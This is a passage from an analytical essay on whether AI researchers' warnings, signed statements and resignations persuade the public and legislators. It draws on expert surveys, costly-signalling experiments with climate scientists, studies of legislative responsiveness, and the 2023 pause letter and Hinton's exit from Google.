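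AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, it invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues to take the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, typically $50. The group received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, figures repeated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. AI Impacts randomly gave other respondents a version about humans failing to control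 AI or one limited to the next 100 years. The median for every version was 5 or 10 percent.

Researchers who were frightened of AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Self-selection can matter a great deal. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent. But AI Impacts found that researchers who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed campaigners can't explain the result. The same finding makes the number weaker evidence of concern, because people who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to be very worried about it.

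Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, about 1,300 researchers would still have put the risk at 5 percent or more, because at least half of those who responded did. That is roughly four times the number who had signed the extinction statement at its launch. So in 2023 the belief that AI carried a substantial risk of catastrophe was not confined to company heads with something to sell, although this doesn't show whether any particular company head was sincere.

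Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. If many sceptics also declined, the answers would overstate concern. AI Impacts reports that about 95 percent of people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in protest partway through. But that figure leaves out people who, like Dietterich, read the survey and answered nothing.

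Small probabilities are also hard to express. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers given in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been seen only once, and that respondents who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Both points are reasonable, but it would be unwise to treat 5 percent as a precise measure of anyone's belief. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

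### The newest surveys

The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict the evidence above. The survey team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than requesting probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic.

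| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The survey shows that few researchers ranked extinction first, but it can't show how many thought it a real possibility. A homeowner can think there is a 5 percent chance of a serious flood and still worry most about the mortgage. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by team member Karanam, therefore goes too far when its headline answers "Our survey suggests not".

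The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, since one answer could fall under several categories. That is still a small minority, and only 9 percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The signed statements were therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers worried about most.

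Selection may have affected this survey more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started. Only about 5 percent of the people they invited finished, compared with 14 percent for AI Impacts. It is hard to say which way this biased the answers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more recent estimates from a Delphi study, which collects and refines the judgements of a panel of experts. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. These estimates are not directly comparable to the 5 percent figure, because the examples of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The result is good evidence that these experts expected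 serious trouble soon, but it provides little evidence about whether they expected extinction.

The 2023 survey remains the standard reference for researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction. AI Impacts has described its 2024 results as "coming soon", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human experts. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that researchers' opinions may have changed considerably.

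Surveys of published authors also reveal little about the views of staff at frontier AI companies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations. The whistleblower support group AIWI has invited employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to answer an anonymous survey about their concerns, and plans to publish a report. The answers could help show whether employees who did not sign the July 2026 letter were less worried than the signers or just more cautious.

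## Experiments on whether personal cost makes a warning more believable

Psychologists have tested what people conclude when advocates act on their own message or fail to, whereas signalling theory describes what an observer should conclude when a researcher signs a letter or gives up a job. Most of these experiments are about climate change, where it is easy to describe an advocate's conduct, such as whether a scientist flies or has solar panels.

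### Credibility-enhancing displays

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich introduced the idea of credibility-enhancing displays, actions that a person would be unlikely to take without holding the belief they profess. In one of his examples, it makes sense to trust a person who eats a blue mushroom over one who only says it is safe, because someone who thought it was poisonous wouldn't eat it.

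According to *Explaining costly religious practices*, Henrich's model has a similar logic to Spence's model of job applicants but depends less on what an act communicates. For example, a person may eat a mushroom because they are hungry, not to convince others that it is safe. Henrich's model describes how a belief and the practice it justifies spread together as people imitate others who are numerous or successful.

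A display also doesn't have to be a sacrifice, because someone who knows a mushroom is safe loses nothing by eating it. The theory predicts that people will trust advocates whose conduct fits their message, not that advocates gain trust merely by suffering.

### Solar panels

In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested the idea on a campaign that sold home solar panels at group prices in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer organiser, and about two-thirds of them did not buy panels through the campaign. In the version published in *Nature* in 2018, covering 58 towns, organisers who installed panels recruited 62.8 percent more residents than those who did not. A near-final draft gave 38 percent for 56 towns, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

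Keen organisers might both buy panels and recruit harder, which would produce the same pattern. The team therefore compared organisers by whether their roofs were suitable for panels. An organiser with a badly shaded roof could not install them however keen they were, and roof shape probably has little to do with enthusiasm. In the draft, the estimated effect of an organiser's own installation was still about 27 extra installations per town when the analysis was based on roof suitability.

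The team then ran randomised online experiments with Americans. In one, 200 people read the same appeal from an organiser who either had or had not installed panels, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install them. The average was 5.06 for the organiser with panels and 3.97 for the one without. This gap of 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) is large for an experiment of this kind.

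Another experiment showed that readers used the panels as evidence of what the organiser thought, and mostly stopped when they had better evidence. The 399 participants also read that someone had overheard the organiser speaking in confidence, for or against solar power. With this information, the effect of the organiser's own panels shrank to 0.25 standard deviations. An organiser who had no panels but privately believed in them scored 4.89, while one who had panels but privately doubted them scored 2.46.

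If people judge AI researchers in the same way, a resignation should add most to a warning's credibility when the audience doubts the researcher's sincerity, and little when the researcher's worry is already well known.

The effect was smaller for less familiar behaviour. When 1,206 people read about an organiser promoting one of four rarer practices, such as buying carbon offsets for flights or replacing a grass lawn, the organiser's own participation raised readers' intentions by 0.33 standard deviations.

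All of these experiments compared an organiser who took part with one who chose not to. None included an organiser whose conduct readers didn't know, so the results can't show whether taking part raised trust or declining lowered it. The closest comparison in AI is between a researcher who quits and a company head who warns of extinction but keeps building. The difference in trust could be much smaller between a researcher who quits and an academic who signs a statement but has no AI job to give up.

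### Carbon footprints

In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one public policy, such as a carbon tax. A listener then asked about the researcher's home, which was modest and efficient in half of the versions and large, with a high energy bill, in the other half.

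On a scale from −1 to +1, credibility averaged 0.51 for the researcher with the modest home and 0.07 for the one with the large home. The same team had found almost the same gap in surveys in 2016. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) summarised those surveys as evidence that scientists should follow their own advice.

Part of that gap comes from how the team measured credibility. Participants rated six statements. One was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with the advice, which is close to a check on whether participants had read the story. Others covered sincerity, authority and the quality of the advice. Because the ratings were combined into one score, it can't be used to tell how much perceived sincerity fell.

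The researcher's home had much less effect on support for the policies. For five of the six, support was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when the researcher lived modestly. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the difference was 0.07 points and could easily have been due to chance. Attari and colleagues report that 69 of the 81 participants who found the researcher most credible supported a carbon tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who found the researcher least credible. These figures exaggerate the influence of credibility, because people who already like a carbon tax are probably more willing to believe someone who recommends it. The 0.2-point difference is a better guide because it comes from random assignment.

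In a separate survey of 1,772 people, the team tested whether a researcher could regain lost credibility. Some participants read that the researcher used to fly all over the world or live in a house that used a lot of energy, but had since changed. Reform restored credibility to roughly the level of researchers with low footprints in the 2016 surveys. A complete reformer had moved to a smaller home and installed solar panels. A partial reformer had only fitted efficient light bulbs and turned down the heating or cooling, but regained credibility too.

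The participants judged the researcher by current conduct and forgave the past, which is encouraging for people who helped to build advanced AI and then left. The result gives less support to the idea that credibility rises with the size of the sacrifice, because changing light bulbs is hardly a sacrifice. The survey also measured opinions only minutes after people read the story. A journalist or political opponent has much longer to look for remaining inconsistencies, as in the dispute over the OpenAI shares that Jacob Coxon kept.

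### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people react this way because condemning a practice implies that the speaker doesn't engage in it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation under false pretences. In their experiments, people who condemned bad behaviour seemed more moral than people who directly claimed to behave well. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own conduct.

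Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they do it too, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Inconsistency alone therefore did not explain the dislike of hypocrites, and people seem to have minded the deception.

On this account, an employee who signs a letter about AI risk and names their employer should mostly escape the charge of hypocrisy, because they are open about where they work. The same goes for the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 extinction statement, since their jobs were well known. Critics can still suspect them of marketing, but that is a complaint about their motives rather than about disclosure.

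### Scientists who campaign or risk arrest

Some evidence suggests that campaigning makes scientists seem less objective, and it may also make them seem more sincere. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) summarises American and German surveys by Cologna and colleagues from 2021. In these surveys, advocating climate policies made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest, and more concerned with the interests of society.

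Van Sebille and colleagues then gave 996 Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants, written either neutrally or as advocacy. Readers found the advocate more credible overall, particularly in caring about society, but the advocacy did not make more of them feel called to act. It is hard to tell what produced the gain in credibility, because the professor in the advocacy version also mentions having just removed the tiles from his own garden, which is a small credibility-enhancing display.

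A professor risks little by speaking out but can risk more by joining an illegal protest. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, came closest to comparing a signature with a personally risky act. They showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions, an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest without joining it. In others he took part, and in the rest no scientist appeared. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade at which police arrested protesters.

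Participants trusted Fraser about equally whether he endorsed the protest or joined it. If anything, they trusted him slightly more when he joined, but the evidence was too weak to show whether joining made a difference. Joining rather than endorsing did not seem to help him more when the protest was a blockade with arrests than when it was a march, and the data favoured this conclusion by about 4 to 1. They also favoured, by about 39 to 1, the conclusion that his involvement had no effect on support for drilling.

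These results count against the view that the public reliably rewards personal risk. However, Dablander and colleagues asked how much people trusted Fraser as a source of information about climate change, not whether they thought he was sincere. People can believe a protester is sincere and still prefer to get the facts from someone else, so Dablander and colleagues could have missed a rise in perceived sincerity.

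In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about sincerity and concern. Each American participant read and rated profiles of two environmental scientists. In one study, 491 people compared a scientist who attended rallies with one who gave public lectures and interviews. In the other, 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking a railway with one who only taught and did research. All scores below are on scales from 1 to 7.

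| Rating | Rallies | Lectures and interviews | Arrested | Teaching and research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence or expertise | 5.44 | 5.65 | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Honesty or integrity | 5.53 | 5.55 | 5.33 | 5.98 |
| Concern for the environment | 5.67 | 5.70 | 5.96 | 6.19 |
| Hypocrisy | 2.95 | 2.77 | 2.49 | 1.75 |

Attending rallies made a scientist seem slightly less competent and slightly more hypocritical, but did not detectably change how honest or concerned the scientist seemed. Being arrested lowered the scientist's standing on every measure, including perceived concern for the environment, which was 0.19 standard deviations lower. A simple costly-signal account predicts that perceived concern would be higher.

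This odd result has two likely explanations. Readers already rated the scientist who stayed out of protests 6.19 out of 7 for concern, which left little room for an arrest to raise the rating. The measure also combined whether the scientist cares about the environment with whether the scientist acts in its best interests. A reader who thinks blockades are counterproductive would rate the protester low on the second part, however sincere the protester seemed.

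The results of the experiments by Dablander and by Thürmer appear to conflict because the experiments compared different things. Thürmer and colleagues borrowed their description of the arrest from a 2024 experiment by Friedman, who had found no loss of credibility among students, and their participants rated the arrested scientist about as highly as Friedman's had. Unlike Friedman, they also included a scientist who did no campaigning, and participants trusted that scientist's findings more. An arrest seems to damage trust compared with staying out of politics, but not much compared with milder campaigning. The comparison between milder and riskier campaigning is more relevant to AI, because signing a letter and resigning in protest both involve taking a public position.

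Friedman's students also saw a greater risk to humanity when the scientist had engaged in civil disobedience than when he or she had only urged people to act. A personal sacrifice may therefore make a danger seem more serious without making the person more credible. The students leaned left and supported environmental action, though, so they were unusually receptive.

### From climate scientists to AI researchers

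Few of these experiments involve a loss nearly as large as losing a job. Some don't clearly involve a loss, since Kraft-Todd and colleagues note that most buyers of solar panels in the United States start saving money within a few years. The experiments mainly show that people dislike it when someone doesn't follow their own advice. Quek's experiments did vary the size of the cost and found that a large one usually helped, but they concerned governments' threats of war.

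It is also less clear what conduct would match a warning about AI. A person who recommends solar panels and has a suitable roof ought to buy some. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone might reasonably quit or stay to work on making it safe. People who think staying is consistent with the worry have no reason to believe an employee less for keeping the job after signing a letter. Resigning should add the most credibility among people who think anyone truly frightened would leave.

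Most of the climate experiments also asked people to copy the advocate by saving energy or installing solar panels. Hardly anyone who hears an AI researcher's warning has a job at an AI company to quit, and the researcher usually wants the public to support a policy. The small effect on policy support in Attari's study is therefore a better guide to the effect of such warnings than the large effects on credibility or on plans to install panels.

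An arrest is also an imperfect stand-in for a resignation. Blocking a railway inconveniences other people and breaks the law, so some of the disapproval in Thürmer's study was probably of the tactic. Resigning does neither, so it might gain more trust than these results suggest. But the experiments told readers directly about the relevant conduct, whereas someone who sees a headline about a resignation may never learn what the researcher gave up.

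There is little direct evidence about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. The passages made different arguments in different styles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the text.

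The Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 had no such variation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent among 89 attendees who answered both surveys. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and none raised them. A warning can evidently raise newcomers' estimates, at least briefly, but the surveys don't show whether it mattered who gave it.

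No published experiment seems to have compared a signature on an AI warning with a resignation, or given people the same warning from an executive, an academic, a current employee and a former one. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Participants could read identical words from a researcher who signs and stays, one who leaves for an equally well-paid job, or one who leaves and forfeits a stated amount of stock. They could then rate the researcher's sincerity and objectivity separately from the danger.

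Such a study would still need to include officials, since the climate experiments recruited members of the public and students. Legislators have staff who can check a claim, and they answer to voters, so they may care less about whether a researcher is sincere than about who else is making the same request.

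## How legislators respond to cheap and costly appeals

Politicians often judge how much people care about an issue by how many go to some trouble over it. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) models how a rational leader should interpret such turnout. Each citizen in the model has some private information about which policy is better, and protesting takes time or money. Everyone is tempted to stay at home and let others protest, but Lohmann showed that some self-interested people will still take part.

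The size of the crowd can be misleading because some extremists protest regardless of what they know, while moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies don't protest. The people Lohmann calls activist moderates care enough to protest, but do so only if their information supports it. The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy if enough people remain.

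Suppose a leader expects 2,000 committed campaigners at any march against a policy and will change it if at least 500 other people come. A march of 2,600 would change the policy, but a march of 2,300 would not. On an issue with no committed campaigners, 600 marchers would be enough. By the same reasoning, an official reading a statement about AI should give little weight to signers who have campaigned against the technology for years and more to those nobody expected to sign.

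Costly action doesn't always help people choose well. In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (1994), Lohmann found that campaigning before a vote can add noise to the result and may do more harm than good.

### Protests and votes in the US House

Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, tested a related idea on members of the US House of Representatives. Gause assumes that legislators want to be re-elected and need to know which complaints could lose them votes. People with money and free time can protest over something fairly minor, so their protests are an ambiguous sign of how upset they are. People who risk losing wages or being arrested will usually protest only if they are very upset, so ignoring them is riskier for a legislator.

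Gause studied protests over civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties that the New York Times reported between 1991 and 1995. Research assistants matched them to bills that came before the House in the same congressional session and coded whether the representative of the protesters' district voted as the protesters wanted. Gause explained in Good Authority's *Black people have protested police killings for years* (2020) that the study treated protests by Black, Latino and Asian American groups as costlier than protests by white groups, and protests by poor people as costlier than protests by affluent people.

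Gause published the full results in a 2022 book, which Schmidt summarised for the University of California San Diego in *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*. Legislators were 46 percent more likely to support the demands of Black protesters, and 40 percent more likely to support those of Latino protesters, than those of white protesters. They were 32 percent more likely to support low-income protesters than higher-income protesters. The Good Authority article, which Gause wrote before finishing the book, gives 44 and 39 percent for the first two comparisons and the same 32 percent for the third.

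These figures appear to be gaps in percentage points. If legislators sided with affluent protesters 40 percent of the time, for example, a 32-point gap would mean they sided with low-income protesters 72 percent of the time. A 32 percent relative increase would bring the figure to only 53 percent. Either way, the estimates compare one kind of protest with another and don't measure how many votes any protest changed.

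Gause could not assign protests to districts at random, and a representative whose constituents hold civil rights marches may already agree with them. According to *Critical Dialogue*, Han's review of the book, Gause's analyses accounted for each legislator's party, background and electoral security, as well as the size, tactics and media coverage of the protests. These adjustments make the result more convincing but can't remove every such difference.

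The measure of cost is a more serious problem for applying the result to resignations. Gause inferred cost mainly from who was protesting and did not record what each person gave up. Legislators may have supported Black protesters because the protest showed intense concern, or because they thought Black constituents had a stronger claim on civil rights questions, and both explanations predict the same votes. Gause also surveyed elected officials and their staff, and Han reports that their answers largely fitted the theory, but the survey was small.

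A second dataset, on protests that 20 city newspapers reported in 2012, is closer to comparing signing a statement with doing something harder. Legislators were 10 percent more likely to vote in support of in-person protests than online ones, such as petitions and social media posts. So effort made some difference, but much less than the protesters' identity did in the main results.

A favourable vote may also do little to change policy. Gause told Schmidt that some legislators tried to reform policing after the George Floyd protests of 2020, but police unions and institutional rules hindered them.

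### Email and mass comments

Legislators could once tell from a sackful of letters that somebody had spent a lot of time or money on an issue. Cluverius (2017) argues in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* that email ended this, because producing ten thousand messages now costs about as much as producing a hundred. Legislators therefore have to judge a message by whether they trust its source.

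Cluverius tested the argument in a survey of state legislators. Message volume had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to less prominent ones. Survey answers are weaker evidence than votes, since legislators may not know what sways them and may not want to admit that a mass email campaign does.

Two experiments on real votes were more encouraging for people who send messages. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails supporting a bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of research on contacting legislators, reports that the emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, even though each legislator received only about three. The review attributes the effect to how few people each New Hampshire legislator represents, about 3,000. Each member of Congress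 represents hundreds of thousands and in 2013 typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week, so three more would hardly stand out.

The other experiment, in Michigan in 2011, concerned a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and connected willing ones to their legislator's office (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Bergan and Rick Cole had randomly assigned each legislator to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

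The number of calls had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Bergan suggests that state legislators seldom hear from constituents about most issues, so a handful of calls may be enough. This helps reconcile the experiments with Cluverius's survey, because a legislator can learn from the first few messages that someone cares, even if the next forty add nothing.

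Bergan had expected phone calls to work better than email. His conclusion to the New Hampshire study, reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), cites polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to calls and visits. The later estimate for calls was smaller than the one for emails. This gives no support to the idea that a more laborious message has a larger effect, though it doesn't show that emails work better, because the two experiments differed in state, year and bill. Bergan also warns that any effect would probably be smaller on a polarising or heavily publicised issue, which AI had become by late 2026.

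Mass campaigns seem to do worst with regulators. US agencies invite the public to comment on draft rules, and organisations often ask their supporters to submit identical or nearly identical comments. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,049 such campaigns across 22 sets of rules that the Environmental Protection Agency considered between 2012 and 2017. In its replies, the agency mentioned the campaigns at a lower rate than other comments. An earlier working paper, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), found a limited procedural response and no substantive one. Aryamala Prasad, a member of the research team, concluded in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* that the agency reviewed the campaigns in detail but that their effect on final rules might be negligible.

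Regulators don't stand for election, so they have less reason than legislators to care how many people sent the same comment, and extra copies give them no new facts. For the same reasons, an AI statement that gives no evidence beyond its list of names would probably have less influence on an agency writing technical rules than on a legislator.

### When cheap appeals succeed

Letters of support appear to have helped some bills in California. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, examined 1,914 bills from 2001 to 2020 about sectors affected by climate change. Organisations can write to a legislative committee for or against a bill at little expense, and the committee's published analysis lists the writers. Bills were more likely to get through committee when the supporting letters came from a wider mix of organisations. Committees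 were the main obstacle, since 41 percent of the bills failed there and only about 3 percent failed later.

Cohen and colleagues think that a varied group of supporters shows legislators that a bill has broad backing and is likely to survive later votes. They cite Lorenz, who studied more than 4,700 bills in Congress and found that the variety of interests in a coalition mattered more to a bill's fate in committee than the coalition's size or money. An AI statement might be informative in the same way if its signers normally disagree about politics or technology.

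The California study shows a correlation, which could arise because organisations prefer to write in support of bills that already have a good chance of passing. But the correlation was strongest when well-established groups such as the League of Conservation Voters lobbied little or not at all, so the letters are less likely to have been merely a by-product of expensive lobbying.

An experiment in New Mexico provides clearer evidence that constituents can influence votes without sacrificing anything. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly selected half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. In an abstract quoted by Washington Monthly, they reported that these legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than colleagues who did not get the results. Answering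 a survey takes a few minutes, but legislators can learn from the results what share of their district holds a view, which is hard to learn from emails.

Messages that take little effort to send can also work by burdening the office that receives them. LegBranch's *Legislative staff are spending an increasing amount of time on constituent services* points out that mass campaigns place a significant burden on Congress and suggests that this is probably part of why they work. A campaign could then get attention without convincing anyone that its supporters were especially worried.

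### Voters and experts

Voters who protest give their legislator reliable evidence about their own priorities. If 500 people are angry enough to march, their anger matters for the next election even if they are wrong about the policy. But when a researcher warns about AI, the legislator needs to know whether the warning is true.

The electoral part of Gause's theory hardly applies to AI researchers. Even if all 1,134 people who signed the July 2026 employees' letter on its first day had lived in the same House district, they would have made up less than 0.2 percent of its residents. In a reply published with Han's review, Gause argues that groups gain influence partly by showing that they can mobilise again if officials ignore them. Protesters from Ferguson, Missouri, tried and failed to unseat their representative, William Lacy Clay, in 2016. In 2020 voters replaced him with Cori Bush, a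 Ferguson activist. A researcher can't resign from the same job twice, and one person's vote is not enough to threaten an official.

Gause's argument about resources also gives officials a reason to be cautious about appeals from AI researchers, who tend to be well paid and can easily get journalists' attention. A letter from them is closer to a protest by affluent people than to one by people who can barely spare the time. A resignation that forfeits a large share grant is harder to dismiss, but Gause's study provides little evidence about such cases because it didn't compare rich people who gave up a lot with rich people who gave up nothing.

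Lohmann's way of discounting turnout applies more directly, because the people in that model have information about which policy is better. An official can ask which researchers would have signed or resigned regardless of what they had seen at work, and give more weight to the rest. In Lohmann's related model of lobbying, *Information, Access and Contributions* (1993), groups whose interests match those of the policymaker's constituents get access without paying and report truthfully, while groups with conflicting interests have to pay to be believed. An AI executive whose word officials would otherwise discount as self-interested could therefore become more believable by giving something up.

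Legislators' trust in the source matters for expert information as well as for the emails in Cluverius's study. *Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2024) reports four field experiments in which state legislators received policy information. The information had no reliable effect when it came from lobbyists, but the same kind of information influenced legislators when it came from a member of the legislature's staff, who hadn't sacrificed anything to provide it. An AI researcher who wants to change a legislator's mind may therefore do better by first convincing an adviser the legislator already trusts.

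People may also trust someone who argues against their own side. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes an online experiment in which Adam Berinsky divided about 1,600 Americans into five groups. Support for President Obama's health care law was 51 percent in the group that read no rumour about it and 42 percent in the group that read that it would create "death panels". When a Republican corrected the rumour, support was 48 percent, compared with 37 percent when a Democrat did. A nonpartisan correction did nearly as well as the Republican's, at 46 percent, so speaking against one's own side may have helped mainly by removing the suspicion of bias. The participants were members of the public, but legislators have at least as much reason to suspect people who would benefit from being believed.

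The content of expert testimony can also matter. Apollonio and Bero (2009) examined testimony on state laws restricting smoking at work. States where witnesses discussed scientific evidence more tended to pass stronger laws, regardless of whether supporters or opponents of the law were more numerous. States that already wanted strong laws may have invited more scientists, so the testimony may not have caused the difference.

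A warning without evidence can still lead a politician to look for some. Rasmusen (1993) proposed that people send messages with no informative content in the hope that a politician will take the issue more seriously, investigate it and agree with them. This explanation seems to fit AI warnings better than Gause's does. A legislator can't look up how angry voters are but can ask a company for its test results or call its staff to a hearing. A dramatic resignation might prompt that inquiry, and the legislator could then judge the danger without deciding how sincere the researcher was.

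Resignations and statements can also reach legislators through the public. If a researcher's warning frightens enough people into calling their representatives, the evidence on how legislators respond to constituents becomes relevant again.

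## The two statements and Hinton's departure in 2023

Three prominent warnings about AI appeared within ten weeks in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter 22 March, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May, and the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement on 30 May. These events are a poor test of whether signing a statement or leaving a job moves politicians more, partly because Hinton probably gave up little by leaving, and partly because ChatGPT already had politicians' attention.

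### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every major developer. AI laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit how well the laboratories followed them. The institute also asked governments for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and tracking of large pools of computing power.

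In one passage, the institute challenged OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The institute replied that this point had come. OpenAI could continue without breaking a commitment, because it had never said when that point would be.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first learned of it when asked to sign. Signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

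Most signers gave up only a few minutes, but the DeepMind and Microsoft employees took a bigger risk because they were publicly asking their own employers to stop work. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) notes that news emerged after the letter that Musk was backing his own competitor to ChatGPT. He may have stood to gain, since a pause at the leading companies could have given a newcomer time to catch up.

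The institute's checks on signers failed at first, and early versions of the list included Sam Altman, Bill Gates, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, none of whom had signed. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* pointed out that the false Altman signature made him appear to be asking his own company to stop. The institute said that people had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that some had maliciously added names. It stopped displaying new signatures until it had checked them. It told Vice that it had verified every signer through direct communication, but in its FAQ it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

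Published totals for the letter range from about 1,100 to more than 30,000. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and newspapers were citing about 1,800 around 1 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'*. Vice's article, which seems to date from the same week, gives a total of more than 30,000. The most likely explanation is that the lower figures counted displayed names and Vice's counted everyone who had filled in the form, although Vice may have updated its figure later.

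The public total then caught up, reaching over 27,000 in May, according to Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, and more than 30,000 in September, according to the institute. The institute's page now shows 31,810, so nearly everyone who signed did so in the first six months. In its FAQ, dated 31 March, the institute claims over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors as signers, which is already more than the newspapers' total for all signers. But the institute kept revising that page, so those numbers may be later too.

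### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for his work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. He told the New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work and that it was hard to stop "bad actors" from using AI for harm. He made no formal request to companies or governments. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he had not signed the pause letter, although he thought companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. That view is close to what the letter asked for, so his missing signature did not mean he was unconcerned.

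It is hard to call his exit a costly refusal. He was 75, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* describes his job at Google as part-time. Brown reports that he left partly because of his age. He had joined in 2013, when Google paid $44 million for a company he had started with two of his students, so he probably had little need of the salary. It isn't clear whether he gave up any unvested shares. He also had less to fear from an industry blacklist than a 30-year-old researcher would.

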